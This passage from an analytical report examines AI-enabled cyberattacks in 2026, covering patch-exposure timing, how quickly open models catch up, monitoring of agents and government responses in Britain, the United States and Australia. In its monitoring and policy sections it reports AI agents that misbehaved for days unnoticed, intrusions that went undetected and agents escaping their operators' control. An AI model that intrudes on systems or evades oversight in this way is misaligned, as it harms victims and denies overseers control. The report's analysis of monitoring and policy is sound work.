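Horne makes a version of this argument in which he blames the owners of the computers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he describes organisations that bought technology "on the cheap", kept using it after its makers stopped supporting it and gave people more access than they needed. His best recent example is a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led NCSC to send 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations. But he also sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, so he agrees with the first group about the size of the problem and with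 the second about its cause.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general case for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and argue that its effects depend on how quickly organisations adopt it, which usually happens much more slowly than laboratory progress. They recommend defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses. In cybersecurity, they expect AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before attackers find them.

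However, slow adoption may offer little protection here. A hospital has to pay for new security software, test it and train its staff, while a criminal can try a new hacking tool immediately. Vapor Panda was using its new agent harness on a large scale within days. If defenders adopt AI as slowly as a normal technology and attackers don't, the gap between them will grow.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

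Neither side claims that AI helps only attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written jointly with NCSC, discusses using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats better. According to techUK, AI found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities in government code during a pilot of the NCSC's Project DROMOS. The two sides disagree about whether ordinary organisations will benefit in time.

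The answer depends partly on how quickly an organisation installs updates. Suppose attackers used to need 10 days to turn a new patch into an exploit and now need one. The table shows how long a machine is then exposed before its owner installs the patch.

| Owner installs the patch after | Exposed before | Exposed now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 days | 4 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 29 days |
| 90 days | 80 days | 89 days |

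The slowest owner is still the most exposed, but the fastest is no longer fully protected. Faster attackers also catch organisations that were careful by the old standard, so neglect explains only part of the new danger. The table leaves out the number of attackers, which matters most to the slowest owner. If many more people can write the exploit, 89 days of exposure becomes much more dangerous than 80 days used to be.

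NCSC expected this unequal outcome in 2025. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and considered a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems almost certain. The repair figures from 2026 are consistent with that forecast, with Mozilla far ahead of most other software makers. Badly designed help can also make matters worse. Just Security reports that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving many poor AI-written ones.

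### Do tests without defenders predict real attacks?

Testers are as cautious as sceptics about what the tests show. According to Help Net Security, AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Haigh gave the same warning about "Zero Energy". People who see a break with the past reply that many real networks are unmonitored at night, while those who see continuity point out that models are bad at avoiding detection.

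Of four victims in the real incidents of 2026, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. The Australian government and the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted learned of theirs from the developers. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often victims detect intrusions, and the sample is biased because the developers found some of them by searching their own records. But the cases do show that an agent doesn't always need much skill at hiding to go unnoticed by its victim.

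A cyber range with a working security team would provide better evidence. Testers could measure how long an agent goes undetected and how far it gets before defenders stop it, as well as whether it could reach the goal without defenders.

### How fast does the ability spread to open models?

Screening users gives little protection once anyone can download an equally capable model. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that criminals would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and in 2025 it judged wider access to be highly likely.

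Open models were about seven months behind closed ones on one of AISI's ranges. If that gap holds generally and the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. That lead is useful, but open models would gain any particular ability about seven months later. AISI's forecast that open models may match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in 2027 is consistent with this lag.

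Exploit writing looks less alarming, because the open model tested on ExploitGym was much further behind. A lag measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. The hardware requirement Tait points to also slows the spread a little, because few criminals own machines that can run the largest open models. But they can rent them, and a company that rents out computing power may see little of what its customers do with it.

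### Can monitoring keep pace?

Hartman and Martin think that monitoring would have prevented much of the trouble in 2026. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, agrees that monitoring is necessary, but said in an NCSC statement after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. He called for real-time oversight of agents and plans for when something goes wrong.

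The evidence supports Whitehouse's distinction. AISI's agents misbehaved for three days before anyone noticed. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that could block an action in progress caught what a later review of the model's reasoning would have missed. But a monitor that stops an agent immediately will sometimes stop legitimate work too, which is the trade-off Hartman describes.

All these monitors watch a company's own agents. A hostile group will not install one, so its victims have to detect the attack themselves. In 2025, the NCSC expected teams of people and machines to be harder to identify and track unless defenders also got effective AI help. There is little public evidence yet on whether that help is arriving quickly enough.

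### What governments have done

Britain has mainly paid for defence and testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government announced the following sums in the autumn of 2026:

- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that tracks vulnerabilities in real time
- £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" of automated defences
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents
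- £24 million to strengthen public bodies with AI.

It also cut the price of Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures, by 75% for smaller businesses, to between £80 and £125 before tax. This measure costs the least per organisation reached and best fits Horne's diagnosis. The £40 million unit makes sense only if the government expects agents to keep escaping their operators' control.

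In March 2026, the White House promised in its cyber strategy to adopt agents quickly, both to defend networks and to disrupt opponents, Just Security reports. In June, the United States restricted access to two advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a restriction can delay misuse of the models it covers, but it becomes less useful as other developers catch up. The IAPS researchers doubt that states would accept a ban on autonomous attack agents. They propose narrower limits, including a promise never to use such agents against nuclear command systems and a requirement for senior approval of risky operations.

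Australia's review of the Medicare break-in produced 18 recommendations in November, including compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour. In the United States, a 2022 federal law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

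Neither American rule would necessarily have led to the year's break-ins being reported. A victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and then only the developer knows about it. But California defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in like the one at Medicare, which hurt nobody, would probably not qualify. Australia's proposal could cover such cases if the final rules include unauthorised access that causes no harm.
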